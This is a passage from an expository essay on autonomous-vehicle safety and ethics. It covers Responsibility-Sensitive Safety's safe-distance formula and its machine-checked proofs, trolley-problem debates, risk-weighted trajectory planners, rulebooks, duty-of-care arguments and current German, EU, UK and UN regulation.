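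The model, GPT-4.1, formalised 15 of the 20 rules correctly (75 per cent) with this prompt. It got 12 right (60 per cent) when it translated directly from ordinary language and 11 (55 per cent) from an approximate form of Logical English, although it had 19 worked examples in both cases. The ranking is uncertain because the sample is small, and the true accuracy of the best method could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may do better.

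Even so, accuracy per rule has to be very high before people can stop checking the translations. If a model translated a code of 313 rules with 75 per cent accuracy, about 78 would be wrong. At 99 per cent, about three would still be wrong, and nobody would know which ones without checking.

Grammatical errors are easy to prevent. To translate instructions for robots, Schön and colleagues use a small model to answer preset questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a certain place. A fixed program then assembles the formula from the answers, so the output always obeys the grammar of temporal logic. But they point out that a grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning, as our first attempt at the stop sign did. They measure accuracy by comparing each output with a formula known to express what the user intended. No such formula exists for much of traffic law, because courts have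 not yet decided what the words require.

Distance is an exception. Once somebody has fixed the assumptions about speeds, reaction time and braking, they can use physics to calculate how much room a car needs to avoid hitting the one in front.

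## Proving that a car keeps a safe distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at Mobileye, built a safety model on this kind of calculation, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They want to prove only that a car never causes a collision, not that it is moral or obeys the entire traffic code. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas took the right-of-way rule discussed above from RSS.

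The word "causes" matters because, as in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's motorway model, a reckless driver can hit a car whatever it does. A car with others ahead, behind and on both sides has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A careful driver allows for a sudden stop by the car in front, but not for every car around her swerving at once. RSS puts numbers on what a driver should allow for. It formalises five rules that the authors regard as common sense:

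- Don't run into the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Wait until others give you the right of way.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.

The authors want a proof because they think a record of safe driving can't establish that a car is safe enough. They put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving, and they expect society to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

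### How much room the follower needs

Two cars are driving in the same lane. In the worst case the follower must allow for, the leader brakes as hard as the model permits just when the follower is accelerating. Let *v* be the follower's speed and *u* the leader's. The follower takes ρ seconds to react and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the leader never brakes harder than *B*.

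While it is reacting, the follower covers *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² metres and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*ρ. It needs another (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* metres to stop. The leader stops after *u*² / 2*B* metres. The gap has to make up the difference:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The follower takes half a second to react, during which it may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4. The leader can brake at 8. The follower covers 10.4 metres while reacting, reaches 21.5 metres per second, and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The leader stops after 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the follower commits to braking at 6 instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the minimum gap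 to about 24.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| none | 43 m |
| follower brakes at 6, not 4 | 24 m |
| follower does not accelerate while reacting | 35 m |
| leader can brake at 10, not 8 | 48 m |
| follower takes 1 second to react | 63 m |
| leader can stop instantly | 68 m |

An engineer can't keep shrinking the gap by promising that the follower will brake harder. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough if the leader can brake harder than the follower. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls this assumption crucial. If the follower brakes at 9 m/s² and the leader at 6 m/s², the cars are closest while both are still moving, and the formula gives a gap of 2.7 metres when they need 4.5.

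### From one gap to a whole journey

In RSS, a situation is *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than the minimum, and RSS prescribes a *proper response*. During its reaction time, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops, it must stay stopped while the situation is dangerous. The leader must not brake harder than *B*.

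The proof that the follower never hits the leader uses induction, showing that each stretch of the journey begins safely if the previous one did. At the start, the follower is stationary and the gap is safe. While the gap remains safe, the cars cannot collide, since touching cars have no gap. Suppose the gap then becomes too small. Just before that moment, it was large enough for the follower to react, brake and stop in time even in the worst case, and the proper response never leads to a worse outcome than that case. So either the gap becomes safe again or the follower stops without hitting anything. The next stretch begins when the gap is safe again, and the same reasoning applies. The proof therefore covers a journey of any length, although the car only has to check its current gap and speeds.

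Cars also move sideways, so RSS defines a minimum sideways gap in the same way. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The proper response depends on which gap became too small last. If a car drifts towards another beside it, both must stop moving towards each other. If one car closes in on another from behind, the follower must brake. If two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake. At 20 metres per second, braking at 4 metres per second squared, they need about 136 metres between them. Junctions need further definitions, because otherwise a car on the main road would have to slow down for every car waiting at a side road.

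The problem stays manageable on a busy street because the car can treat each neighbour separately. Each one sets an upper limit on how hard our car may accelerate, and if it obeys the lowest limit it obeys them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules to make this possible. If they had also required the car in front to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

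They conclude that there will be no collisions if every car on a road of parallel lanes responds properly, and they extend the approach to junctions, pedestrians and hidden areas. Hidden areas require more assumptions. In the example of the child behind the van, somebody has to decide how fast an unseen pedestrian might run.

### Checking the proofs by machine

These proofs were written by hand, and hand-written proofs can contain mistakes. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, rewrote the rules for a straight road in precise mathematics and posed five problems for automatic verification tools:

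- Do the rules prevent every collision if all cars follow them?
- Do they still prevent collisions if positions are slightly off?
- Can cars follow the rules at all?
- Can they still follow them if they deviate slightly from the planned motion?
- Does every collision have at least one responsible party?

As with the junction rule, a car that never moves is trivially safe, so the questions about whether cars can follow the rules matter. Roohi and colleagues examined nine tools and found that none could even express the problems. For example, none could represent a car that reacts to a delayed picture of the road.

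The exercise also exposed flaws in the original definitions. Roohi and colleagues read them to mean that a car that stopped in a dangerous situation could never move again. They also noticed that RSS allows time for the car to react but assumes that its data on everyone's speed is current. If the data is half a second old and the car needs another half-second to act, the total delay is one second. For two cars, an engineer could count both delays in ρ, which raises the minimum gap in our example from 43 to 63 metres, but the researchers were not sure how to repair the rules in general.

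Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, instead used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They proved that the minimum gap is safe for two cars driving in the same direction and for two cars driving towards each other. The main idea is that, at every moment of the drive, the follower braking at *b* would stop no further along the road than the leader braking at *B*. They also proved that the gap is the smallest possible under these assumptions, so if the follower is any closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash.

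Their proof covers any acceleration within the car's limits while the gap is safe. An engineer can write a specific controller, prove that it stays within that range and translate it into Python without losing the guarantee, apart from rounding errors. Strauss and Mitsch also derived a runtime monitor from the proof. They tested it on a simulated car with a faulty controller, which kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the crash that followed. The model leaves out tyre friction, and Strauss and Mitsch have not yet completed the proof for sideways movement, which is harder because a car can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping in between.

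### Getting to the hard shoulder

A car can follow the original rules perfectly and still end up in the wrong place. Suppose it has a fault and must stop at a particular point on the hard shoulder, two lanes to the right. If a gap in the traffic closes on the way, the proper response is to brake. The car hits nobody, but it may stop in the middle of the motorway instead of reaching safety.

*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo et al., 2022) extends RSS so that its rules guarantee that the car reaches its goal as well as avoiding collisions. The proofs use a logic described in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023). Each statement in the logic has four parts: a condition that must hold at the start, the manoeuvre, the result at the end, and a safety property that holds throughout. If the result of one manoeuvre meets the starting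 condition of the next, the two proofs combine into one.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that the proof for stopping on the hard shoulder starts from the goal and works backwards. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it must be on the hard shoulder at least that far before the stopping point. If each lane change takes 3 seconds, the car travels 30 metres during each one, so it must begin the second change at least 42.5 metres before the stopping point and the first at least 72.5 metres before it. Each change also needs safe gaps in the new lane. By checking these conditions, the car can determine before it leaves its lane whether it can finish the manoeuvre. Hasuo and colleagues report that the extended rules,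 tested within a larger driving system, were effective at both avoiding collisions and reaching the goal.

Someone still has to derive and prove a rule for each of the many kinds of situation. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the same logic for intersections. Hasuo thinks the effort is worthwhile because a rule, once proved, stays proved and other engineers can use it for decades. The mathematics will still hold, but a rule that assumes today's tyres and brakes may need new numbers later.

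### Products, standards and tests

RSS does not require the rest of the car to be built on logic. Hasuo describes an arrangement in which a complex planner, which may be a neural network, drives under a runtime monitor. When a gap is about to become too small, the monitor hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response, and the planner takes over again once the gap is safe. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. In situations that no proved rule covers yet, the planner drives without a proof of safety.

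This makes RSS much easier to adopt than Bringsjord and Sen's proposal to rewrite the car's software from scratch. Strauss and Mitsch report that Mobileye has based its self-driving car on RSS. An open software library lets other developers check the rules in simulators such as Baidu's Apollo. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to human-driven cars, where it triggers preventive braking.

RSS also influenced the engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022. Hasuo writes that supporters of RSS promoted it in several standards bodies, and singles out the work towards this standard as notable. The standard lists the kinds of assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake. It doesn't set values for these assumptions or require anyone to use RSS.

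Researchers also use RSS to judge and create tests. Reimann, Mansion and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, use its safe distance to define the dangerous situations in an international standard for safety testing. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as an additional check when deciding whether a car could have avoided a simulated crash. It relies mainly on a driver model linked to the UN rules for automated lane keeping. That model brakes gradually as the risk grows, which is closer to what people do than a switch between "safe" and "dangerous".

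### Policy choices in the braking figures

The difference between 43 and 24 metres shows that physics alone does not determine a safe gap. Someone has to decide how hard a car should be prepared to brake, how quickly it should react and how hard the car in front might brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and want regulators to set the values, which could differ between robots and human drivers and between dry and icy roads. If regulators assumed very hard braking by the car in front, real cars would almost never exceed it, but the self-driving car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow.

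The choice affects both traffic flow and passengers. If each car is 5 metres long and all drive at 20 metres per second, a lane with gaps of 43 metres carries about 1,500 cars an hour, and one with gaps of 24 metres carries about 2,500. The shorter gap requires cars to brake at 6 metres per second squared, which is hard on a standing bus passenger. Reaction time also affects the gap. In our example, each extra tenth of a second adds nearly 4 metres. That would matter for a car that sends some of its computing to a remote server. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to this design.

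*ScenePilot* (2026) calls the safe distances intentionally conservative. This suits a car on the road but not the design of tests, since the rule would exclude many near-crashes that a car could still avoid. The gap is large because the model assumes a rare combination of bad luck, such as the follower accelerating hard at the instant the leader slams on the brakes. Other drivers may also move into a 43-metre gap, and the self-driving car has to drop back each time, which could hold up traffic.

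The RSS paper anticipates this problem. It rejects the idea that a careful car must never make anyone else slow down, because such a car could hardly ever change lanes in heavy traffic. Under RSS, a car may merge in front of another as long as the other can respond with reasonable braking. *Vision Zero* also argues that the rules should permit agile driving. RSS is therefore more cautious than many people when following, but fairly assertive when merging. Whether a fleet would slow a city down depends mostly on the parameter values the regulator picks, which the proof doesn't determine.

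### Blame and harm

Suppose the follower keeps exactly 43 metres from the leader. A child runs into the road and the leader brakes at 10 metres per second squared, although the model assumes no more than 8. If the follower brakes at 4, the minimum the model requires, it hits the leader at about 23 km/h. The follower has carried out the basic proper response, and the leader has broken the rules by braking too hard. Under RSS the leader would be to blame, even though braking that hard may have saved the child.

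The fifth rule would prevent this crash. It requires a car to do more than the basic response, if it safely can, when another driver doesn't respond properly. Braking at 5 instead of 4 would have stopped the follower with more than 6 metres to spare. But the rule doesn't change the verdict on the leader. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects more generally that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle helps other road users by departing from the proper response. *Algorithmic Ethics* finds a related fault in its deontic version of the rules, under which a car may facilitate an accident between others.

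Hasuo notes that vague boundaries of responsibility expose manufacturers to unpredictable liability, and that RSS makes the boundaries clear by treating a car that followed its rules as not responsible. But a court could disagree. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe RSS as one interpretation of the duty of care, a duty whose meaning changes as courts decide new cases.

### When braking is not enough

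Sometimes a car can't stop in time to avoid a collision but can still steer around the danger. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found a range of such cases in 1,880 simulations of an emergency involving a truck at a T-junction, which varied the speed, the time left before impact and the grip of the road. By its formula, a car doing 50 km/h on a road with excellent grip can't stop in time if it has less than about 0.7 seconds left before impact.

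RSS allows swerving, and its fifth rule requires it when another driver is at fault. But the car must still meet its obligations to everyone else and stay within the model's limit on sideways acceleration. To move 1.5 metres sideways in 0.7 seconds, a car needs to accelerate at about 6 metres per second squared. If the regulator has set the limit at 1, with ordinary lane changes in mind, the car can move only about 25 centimetres and hits the truck. A higher limit would permit the swerve, but the same limit is used to calculate how far cars could move sideways before they react, so every car would have to leave more room beside it. Engineers could avoid this by setting a separate limit for emergencies.

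The ban on endangering others is harder to relax, because the proof depends on it. Suppose the swerve would take the car slightly too close to a van in the next lane, with a 1 per cent chance of scraping it, while staying in lane would certainly kill a pedestrian. Most people would want the car to swerve. RSS forbids this if it breaks the proper response towards the van, however small the risk, because the model only distinguishes safe gaps from dangerous ones. It can't weigh a death against an unlikely scratch. For the same reason, it can't determine how a car should divide the spare room in its lane between a cyclist on one side and a lorry on the other, as long as both have the minimum safe gap.

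## Ethical trade-offs as risk and legal duty

A car that keeps the minimum safe gap on both sides still has to choose where in its lane to drive. Moving half a metre away from a lorry makes its passenger slightly safer and a cyclist on the other side slightly less safe. Many engineers and lawyers accept that this choice is ethical but think the car can make it without a moral theory, by comparing risks or following the duties the law already imposes on drivers. But the public debate began with a much rarer kind of choice.

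### The trolley debate

The philosopher Patrick Lin asked in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016) what a car should do if it must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. In another case, the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, but hitting him for that reason would punish him for being careful. Lin thought such cases matter even if they are rare. We forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a panic, but a programmer decides in advance, with time to think. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, had argued in 2014 that automated cars will almost certainly crash sometimes, and that some of their decisions before a crash will have a moral component.

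The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, put such dilemmas to the public. In each one, the visitor decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve, knowing who would die in either case. A session had 13 dilemmas, which together tested nine preferences, such as whether to spare the young or the old, passengers or pedestrians, and people who cross legally or jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues reported in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) that visitors from 233 countries and territories had made about 40 million decisions. On average, they preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of East Asian and Islamic countries, and visitors from countries with high economic inequality were more inclined to spare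 people of high status.

A preference for saving the rich is hard to defend, even if many people share it. The visitors were also volunteers, and the website did not give them the option of treating both people equally. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added that option, most of their participants chose it over discriminating by age, sex or status.

Other critics object to the dilemmas themselves. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids pointed out in 2016 that the person at the trolley switch decides alone and on the spot, knows exactly what each choice will do, and can ignore the question of blame. A carmaker plans years ahead with regulators and others, has only probabilities to work with, and has to take legal responsibility seriously. Johannes Himmelreich added in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that a car with enough control to choose its victim will usually have enough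 control to avoid the crash. He thought everyday decisions, such as how fast to approach a crossing with a poor view, deserved more attention. He also saw a political problem, because deciding what one person should do at the switch doesn't settle what a society should do when its citizens disagree.

Bringsjord and Sen called the dilemmas a red herring. Engineers have been similarly dismissive. Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's car, said in 2016 that the answer was almost always to brake hard. Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer behind the social-contract proposal, told Stanford HAI that manufacturers would say they program their cars to be safe, not to solve trolley problems.

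Gerdes thinks this is fair, but that it is also fair to ask what the car would do in an unavoidable collision, because it will do something, whether somebody designed that behaviour or it emerged from other rules. The size of a fleet makes the question harder to dismiss. Suppose that driving slightly closer to cyclists raises the chance of killing one by one in a billion each time a car passes. A fleet that passes cyclists ten billion times a year would kill ten more of them a year on average, even if no car faced a dilemma.

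But this reply also supports the critics. The ten deaths come from a small shift in probability during ordinary driving, and an engineer can't learn how large a shift is acceptable from a dilemma whose outcomes are certain. Goodall himself argued for changing the subject in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016).

### Dividing the risk of a manoeuvre

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this idea into software. At each time step, their planner generates many possible paths. For each path, it calculates every road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. The probability comes from a neural network that forecasts where everyone will move. The harm is a number from 0 to 1, based on how often people in American crash records suffered serious injuries.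 It excludes property damage and does not depend on age or sex.

The harm depends mainly on how abruptly a crash changes a person's velocity. When two objects collide, each one's velocity changes by the other's share of their combined mass multiplied by the speed at which they meet. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 5 metres per second, and the cyclist and her bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms. The cyclist's velocity changes by 1,500/1,590 × 5, or about 4.7 metres per second, and the car's by only 0.3. The model also treats people not enclosed in a vehicle separately.

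The planner then rejects any path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable value. It might stay behind a cyclist, for example, because overtaking would be too dangerous. Among the remaining paths, it chooses the one with the best combined score for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If every path exceeds the maximum, it chooses the one with the lowest risk.

The hard part is combining the risks to different people. Suppose the car is overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches. Path A passes close to the cyclist, and path B leaves her more room but comes closer to the lorry. The risks below leave out the lorry driver and are much too high for ordinary driving, but they keep the sums simple.

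| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist: probability × harm | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.012 × 0.5 = 0.006 |
| Passenger: probability × harm | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 |
| Total risk | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Difference between the two risks | 0.009 | 0 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A car that minimises total risk takes path A, while one that protects whoever faces the highest risk, or tries to make the risks equal, takes path B. Geisslinger and colleagues use all three ideas but, following the philosopher John Rawls, define the worst-off person as the one who faces the greatest possible harm, regardless of its probability. By that measure, path B is worse, because hitting a lorry would hurt the passenger more than a collision with the car would hurt the cyclist. Two engineers could therefore both promise to protect the worst-off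 person but choose different paths.

The planner adds three weighted terms: the average risk, the average difference between people's risks, and the greatest harm raised to a power γ. If γ and every weight are 1, the total is 0.0055 + 0.009 + 0.5 = 0.5145 for path A and 0.006 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.606 for path B, so the car takes path A, which has the lower total. The third term is much larger than the others because it leaves out the small probabilities. The researchers include γ to correct for this. With γ at 10, the third term shrinks to about 0.001 for path A and 0.006 for path B. The totals become roughly 0.0155 and 0.0120, and the car takes path B. The value of γ looks like a technical adjustment, but it determines whether the cyclist or the passenger bears more of the risk.

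Another term gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger themselves. The planner calculates where each road user could legally move, and anyone who collides with the car outside that area counts as responsible to some degree. Motor vehicles always carry a small share of responsibility because they bring more danger into traffic. As printed, however, the formula can favor endangering the responsible person, because the average-risk term is divided by the number of road users and the responsibility term is not. With two road users and a responsibility of 0.6, that person's risk counts as +0.5 in one term and −0.6 in the other. If only these two terms mattered, increasing the person's risk would lower the total that the planner minimizes. Dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users would solve the problem.

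Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The ethical planner gave all its principles equal weight. They ran each planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios in towns, in the countryside and on motorways. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk about as low as the selfish planner did, but posed clearly less risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

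That is encouraging, but the ethical planner was designed to minimise risks calculated by the same model used to score it. The researchers also added up the harm from accidents that occurred in the simulation. By this measure, pedestrians and cyclists fared about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute the difference between the calculated risks and the simulated harm to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They did not test the responsibility term, because the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car.

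### Ranking the rules instead

When a planner adds up scores for safety, comfort and speed, enough comfort or speed can make up for a little extra danger. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by ranking the rules in rulebooks, which were developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each outcome gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with 0 for full compliance. One speed rule multiplies the time a car spends above the limit by its greatest excess speed, so a car that spends 4 seconds above a limit of 45 km/h and reaches 50 km/h scores 4 × 5 = 20.

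If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner first compares possible outcomes by the top rule. It uses the second rule only to break ties, and so on down the list. For example, when the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, a car that can't stop in time will cross the line to avoid an obstacle.

The ranking matters most when every option is bad. In one experiment, researchers presented the planner with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. One was driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other was in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and needed nearly 13 metres to stop, even at its braking limit of 3.5 metres per second squared. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite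 lane, where it had more room to slow down. When the planner ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle.

The second rulebook made the car accept a harder impact to avoid being at fault. This might be right, since the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits would also prefer this choice. At these speeds the difference in harm is probably small, but the car would still stay in its lane if doing so killed someone and swerving only dented a door, because under a strict ranking no amount of harm under a lower rule can outweigh a slight violation of a higher one.

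The designers can soften this by giving two rules the same rank and combining their scores in a weighted sum, but then somebody has to choose weights again. When Censi and colleagues did this for a car that had to change lanes near a junction, the car's path depended on their choice.

A rulebook can also leave some priorities open. If a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane, the car may have to either cross the lane markings to give it plenty of room or stay inside them and squeeze past, depending on which rule comes first. The company used about 15 rules in its cars and estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against frightening farm animals. The researchers put human safety at the top and considered every other priority open for discussion. They thought national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the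 priorities concerning safety and liability after a public debate. But *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists consumer expectation as a source of rules alongside traffic law and local culture, and consumers may expect a car to put its owner first.

### What drivers already owe one another

Gerdes thinks much of this debate has already taken place in legislatures and courts. He and colleagues at Ford started from the company's policy of always following the law and asked when a self-driving car could ethically break a traffic rule. They studied the traffic code, appeal decisions and the instructions judges give to juries. They concluded that a driver owes every other road user a duty of care. Drivers fulfil this duty by obeying traffic laws, except when breaking one is necessary to avoid a collision.

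If a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane and nothing is coming the other way, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid her. Gerdes says this may violate the traffic code but does not break the law. If another car is coming, the self-driving car must not swerve into it, but must do everything it physically can to avoid the cyclist without involving anyone else. Gerdes argues that the conflict is between the car and the cyclist, who caused it, and that people who follow the rules should be able to rely on others not to endanger them.

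He also objects to counting victims on practical grounds. No one knows in advance how the people involved will react or how badly an impact will hurt them, so he considers it practically impossible for a car to calculate which crash does the least harm. This is a good argument against precise comparisons between similar crashes, but it is weaker when the difference in harm is large. A car doesn't need an accurate injury model to rank hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h as worse than scraping a van.

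The swerve that saves a pedestrian at a 1 per cent risk of scraping a van is a difficult case for Gerdes too. A court could find that it does not violate the car's duty to the van's driver, because the duty is to take *reasonable* care, and a small risk of minor damage may be reasonable when a life is at stake. This makes Gerdes's position more flexible than a fixed safety distance, but someone still has to compare probabilities and harms to decide which risks are reasonable.

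His account also works best when someone is at fault. He mentions mechanical failures, fallen trees and sinkholes as other causes of collisions, but in those cases there may be no wrongdoer with whom to resolve the conflict. The child behind the van may also have done nothing wrong if she steps onto a pedestrian crossing. Gerdes could fairly reply that a careful car would have slowed before the crossing, so most of these conflicts would never arise.

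In one respect, Gerdes's rule is stricter than the standard most human drivers follow. He says that a self-driving car should break the law only to avoid a collision, so he rejects the view that it should speed because everyone around it does. Under this rule, a car stuck behind a broken-down van may cross a solid line only if the traffic code contains an exception, because it isn't about to collide with anything. Britain's Highway Code has one for passing a stationary vehicle when the road is clear. Without such an exception, the car would have to wait, although most human drivers would not.

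### What lawmakers have settled

An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry addressed these dilemmas in 20 rules published in 2017. The rules give human life priority over animals and property, and forbid a car to choose between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, but accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These two positions are hard to reconcile, but one interpretation is that a manufacturer may design a car to hurt as few people as possible overall, as long as it doesn't sacrifice an uninvolved person to save others. The commission accepted that it could not write a standard solution for true dilemmas.

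The technical requirements in Germany's autonomous driving law, which took effect in July 2021, include an accident-avoidance system that puts human life first. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law does not specify whether the car may consider how many people each option would endanger.

The European Union's 2022 approval rules contain almost the same ban. They also forbid a car to put the protection of people inside it above the protection of people outside. A car that always put its passengers first, as the 2016 headline about Mercedes suggested, would not comply. Under the rules, a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should also take account of how vulnerable road users are, so it may treat cyclists differently from people in cars. But the rules don't settle the choice between paths A and B. A regulator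 might object that path A gives the cyclist ten times the passenger's risk, while the manufacturer could answer that path B increases the total risk.

The ban on using personal characteristics also creates a problem for planners that consider fault. Suppose a six-year-old runs into the road where she shouldn't. If the planner discounts her risk as it would an adult's, it treats her as responsible for something most of us would excuse. If it makes an exception for children, it is weighing people by age. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty, since a planner can't tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. The safest solution may be to ignore fault whenever a pedestrian is involved, but then the planner can no longer discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop.

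Britain has concentrated on how well the car must drive. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. British courts already use this standard to decide whether a person has committed careless driving. The Act also moves responsibility for how the car drives from the person in it to an authorised company. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but in 2025 the government postponed the system's planned start from 2026 to late 2027, so the new standard doesn't yet govern cars on British roads.

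The international rules approved in June 2026 use a very similar test. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one text is a regulation that binds the countries applying it, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU. The other is a template that each government in a wider group, including the United States and China, can choose whether to adopt. Both require the manufacturer to write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system meets the standard. The authorities or an assessor then review it.

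On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which is binding. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, within about a month.

The international rules offer less guidance on ethical choices than the German ones. The draft of the global template, as quoted by Sidley, requires that the car's driving not cause a collision and that, when a collision is unavoidable, the car "aim to mitigate its severity". In nuTonomy's experiment, the first requirement favours staying in lane and the second favours swerving. The draft contains no numerical thresholds for performance.

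The rules also don't define the careful driver in detail. GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver or specify how a careful driver would behave. The guidance gives neither method preference. The European Union likewise lets the manufacturer define the criteria for acceptable risk, based on accident data, the performance of carefully driven cars and the state of technology. This flexibility is sensible while the technology is changing, but two manufacturers could satisfy their regulators with quite different ideas of careful driving.

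### Where the moral theory went

These approaches have advantages for an engineer. None of them requires a car to reason about morality while it drives. The planner only compares paths for the trip it is already on, so even one that minimises total risk avoids the demandingness problem. Its calculations also account for uncertainty, which the formulas for double effect left out.

The designers still need moral principles. Geisslinger and colleagues openly acknowledge this, and they describe minimising total risk as utilitarian and take their concern for the worst-off from Rawls. Ranking fault above impact speed in a rulebook is also a moral choice, as is Gerdes's refusal to let a car take one life to save five. A utilitarian would disagree with him if the outcomes were certain. Gerdes appeals to the social contract, but explaining why it should bind drivers also requires moral philosophy.

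His best defence is that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. A speed limit of 30 km/h near a school trades children's safety against drivers' time. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both accept it, and a council can change it if residents object. The law gives the engineer an answer with some democratic authority, which no moral theory can do by itself. This defence works well for matters lawmakers have decided, such as the ban on weighing people by age, but lawmakers have not chosen a value for γ.

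Geisslinger and colleagues do not set the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They want society to agree on these values, but they also suggest that countries, or even individuals, might choose different ones. Individual choice would undermine much of what they want to achieve. They cite a study showing that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs, so many owners would presumably give less weight to everyone else's safety. The European rule on people outside the car limits how much owners could reduce that weight.

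Bringsjord and Sen would say that a principle written in logic is easier to inspect than a weight. A ranking such as "safety of people before lane markings" is easy to read and dispute, while hardly anyone could tell from γ = 10 what will happen to a cyclist. But publishing the resulting risks would help more than changing the notation. A regulator could ask how much risk per kilometre a car imposes on cyclists and on its own passengers, then decide whether the division is acceptable. The regulator could ask the same about a neural network that learned to overtake by copying human drivers, where no engineer chose a weight.

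## Learned drivers and the evidence of miles driven

The companies with driverless cars on the road rely mainly on such networks and ask the public to judge the cars by their crash record. Whether this approach is good enough depends on how well a learned driver handles situations that are rare in its training data, and on how much a crash record can prove.

### Learning from recordings

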